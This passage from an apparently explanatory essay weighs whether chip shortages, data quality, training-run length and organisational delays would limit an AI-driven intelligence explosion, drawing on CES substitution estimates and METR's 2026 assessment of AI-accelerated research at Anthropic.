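|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other kinds of work range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, and argued that an intelligence explosion would then stall before software had improved tenfold.

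Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise around whatever they have most of, and fast-thinking AI researchers might do that in days or weeks. The figures also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. If they are right, the speed-up from that change alone would slightly exceed the limit for a ρ of −0.4.

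Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, so if training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those the chips can run. Davidson replies that companies can run far fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow down.

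This reply is weaker if much of the progress came from a few ideas, such as the transformer, that work better in larger runs. In that case, growing the largest runs produced progress as well as using up chips. Davidson concedes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that software might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Halving Forethought's central value of 1.2 gives an r of 0.6, at which progress would slow from the start.

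In the 2025 note, Davidson chose a ρ between −0.2 and 0 and concluded that a shortage of chips would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it would matter earlier, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress at −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at 0. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. The 15% from Epoch AI's more sceptical writer is within that range.

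Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution at AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computation per employee, and they did. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with a rise of about 2.6% in computation per employee, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no limit on the pace of progress.

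Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, measuring the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw computation. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay because the largest runs had grown so much. The new estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, a company would gain nothing by hiring more researchers without also running more large experiments.

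Neither result is reliable. The researchers had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first model depends less on the fixed ratio, but if that model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its answer.

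The two models differ on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can predict how a full-sized AI system will behave from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Human researchers already do this to some extent. AIs doing research would ease the shortage of chips only if they learned to do it better than humans do.

### Data

The supply of good text for training is limited. In the 2026 note, Davidson looked for ways this limit could stop an intelligence explosion and concluded that it would only slow one down. He doesn't expect a shortage of data, because better software by definition includes methods that need less data for the same result, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

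He worries more about the quality of training data. Developers have improved it mostly by collecting what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build exercises from software people wrote. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by inventing problems whose answers it can check. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it uses scarce computation.

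New research methods create another difficulty, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and discussions of it, and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, it will have only its own notes to learn from, and current models learn poorly from so little. An AI might therefore match people at research with existing methods but fall behind them on methods it has just invented.

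Davidson argues that both problems make every step slower by roughly the same proportion, so they don't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive doublings of software would have taken 30, 27 and 24 days. If each takes 50% longer, they take 45, 40 and 36 days, and each is still shorter than the last. He would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

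That conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. Forecasters estimated the returns to research from a period when developers were still adding human knowledge to training data. The returns to inventing better-than-human data could be lower, and they could keep falling as the AI gets further ahead of humans. Because the central estimate of r is only 1.2, a small drop would end the acceleration. But Davidson notes that training data is already close to the best human standard in many areas. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

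### The time it takes to train a new model

An improvement can speed up research only once the AI researchers start using it. Some improvements need only new code. A faster way of moving numbers around a chip, or a better program for dividing a task among copies of a model, can be in use the same day. The code that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was this kind of improvement. Other improvements, such as extra practice at reasoning, can be made by training an existing model further, which may take days or weeks. A new architecture usually requires training a new model from scratch.

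Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. A run of 500,000 ten-second steps, for example, takes 58 days. Dividing each step among more chips helps until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. With more efficient software, a model can reach the same capability in fewer steps, but developers who use that gain to finish sooner can't also use it to make the model more capable.

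During a large training run, researchers can test hundreds of ideas on small models and put everything that works into the next large run. Progress then arrives in jumps every couple of months, though the average pace may hardly change. Long runs slow progress more when an idea works in small models but fails in large ones. Prime Intellect's coding agents could learn from 10,000 training runs in two weeks because each run took minutes, but a developer whose runs last 58 days can complete only six a year.

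### Gains that weaker systems take first

Some people who predict an extremely fast intelligence explosion assume that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it could rewrite itself and become vastly more capable within hours or days. The opposite view is that thousands of engineers, helped by weaker AI systems, will have spent years removing these inefficiencies, leaving only hard problems.

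A large model could not be trained within a few hours, so improvements that fast would have to come from new code. If chips spend 35% of their capacity on useful arithmetic during training, perfect code would make training less than three times as fast. Better code may speed up running a finished model by more, since chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory, but memory speed limits that gain too. A tenfold improvement in a day is therefore conceivable, but a millionfold improvement would almost certainly require new learning methods, and so new training runs.

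The claim is more plausible for a new design that only a few people have studied, like the one Steven Byrnes expects. If such a system could train on a few chips in an afternoon, it could try many versions of itself in a week. An AI built from language models will have much less neglected code to fix, and its training runs will take much longer.

Improvements that weaker AI systems make don't all reduce the headroom, because they also make human-level AI arrive sooner. Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If software and chips improve equally fast, each supplies a factor of about 32. If AI assistance makes software improve three times as fast while chips improve at the old rate, software supplies a factor of about 180 and chips only 5.6. Human-level AI then arrives in half the time, on fewer chips, with software 5.6 times better than it would have been without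 the assistance.

That removes three quarters of an order of magnitude from the headroom, which is very little if the total is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. It affects the returns to research more. In Forethought's calculation, r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress, so it would start at about 1.07 instead of 1.2, and acceleration would be almost imperceptible.

Weaker systems also affect which improvements are left for later ones. They are best at improvements that a computer can test quickly and score automatically, so more of the remaining ones will require large experiments and good judgment about which ideas to test in them. But an improvement that is hard for one researcher may be easy for a better one. Claude Fable 5, for example, got much further than other models in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

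### Acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were already helping their developers enough for an outside group to measure the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, assessing Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It studied internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees.

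METR estimates a twofold speedup on well-specified tasks, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR says it would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

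The estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly solved, which makes further progress harder to measure. The result covers tasks with clear goals, often scored automatically, so it may not hold for messier work.

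The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speedup for the year, only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. People still direct the research. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

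Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but research computation is a separate quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. If both inputs triple, so does the rate of progress, and 45% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the extra computation. He estimates that AI itself accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

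A company can't keep adding research computation on fixed hardware, so if Tadepalli is right, a good part of the speedup at Anthropic would disappear in the situation Forethought's model describes.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the information most useful for estimating headroom. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities.

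Cotra estimates how much extra labour a doubling of progress implies. She assumes software itself is improving about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

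We can't tell from these figures how tightly chips will limit progress. With 12 times the labour, the CES formula makes progress 3.5 times as fast if ρ is 0, 3.0 times if it is −0.2, and 2.6 times if it is −0.4. All three results are roughly compatible with Cotra's estimate for software. But as labour keeps growing, the speedup has no limit if ρ is 0, levels off at 32 times if it is −0.2, and stays below six times if it is −0.4. Under any of these values, we would expect to see no bottleneck yet, which is what METR found.

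The speedup gives only a rough minimum for the headroom that remained in October 2025. If software normally improves tenfold a year and Anthropic's improved two to three times as fast, the company gained two to three orders of magnitude in a year without reaching a visible limit. The designs of late 2025 were therefore probably not within a factor of ten of the best possible. But the tenfold rate is very uncertain, and a year of fast progress is equally consistent with 6 or 16 orders of magnitude remaining.

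### Change outside the laboratory

AI could improve enormously without the rest of the world changing as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative, but they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They reject the idea that superintelligence will simply overcome these limits as technological determinism.

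This position is compatible with any amount of headroom. If a hospital needs three years to approve and introduce a new system, it will take that long whether the software has improved tenfold or a millionfold. A forecaster who accepts this view should estimate when a capability will exist separately from when it will have large effects.

Davidson expects the second date to follow the first closely in competitive industries. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from over 300 years of experience. Companies may refuse to share these records because their methods often set them apart from competitors, but he thinks an AI developer could offer a high price or promise to use the resulting system only for the company that supplied the records. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in these industries within a year of an intelligence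 explosion. He accepts that employees may resist, that laws may cause delays and that firms are often slow to adopt new technology. Kapoor and his colleagues give those obstacles much more weight.

Organisational delays probably matter least inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Even there, people can decide to go more slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's measurements ended the following month, too soon to show whether this had any effect.

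### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued that forecasters had got most of what they could from existing data, and proposed new experiments. One would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms by training models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, then comparing all four combinations. If most software progress came from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely.

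They also suggested giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their discoveries depend on computation. Other experiments would test whether methods that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. Ho and Whitfill warned that only a few organisations could afford to run the largest of these tests.

The published work closest to the last proposal is Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs, but its largest LSTM runs were ten orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training runs of 2026. Prime Intellect gave its agents a lot of computation but did not vary the amount to measure its effect. Nobody seems to have published a trial that assigns budgets at random.

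AI agents should make such a trial easier, because a laboratory can run as many identical copies as it likes and change the number of agents and chips separately. The trial would have to be large, because duplicated work among the agents could easily hide the effect of ρ in a small one. With ten times as many agents on the same chips, the CES formula gives a pace 2.4 times the original if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times if ρ is 0. With a thousand times as many agents, it gives about 5 times and 32 times.
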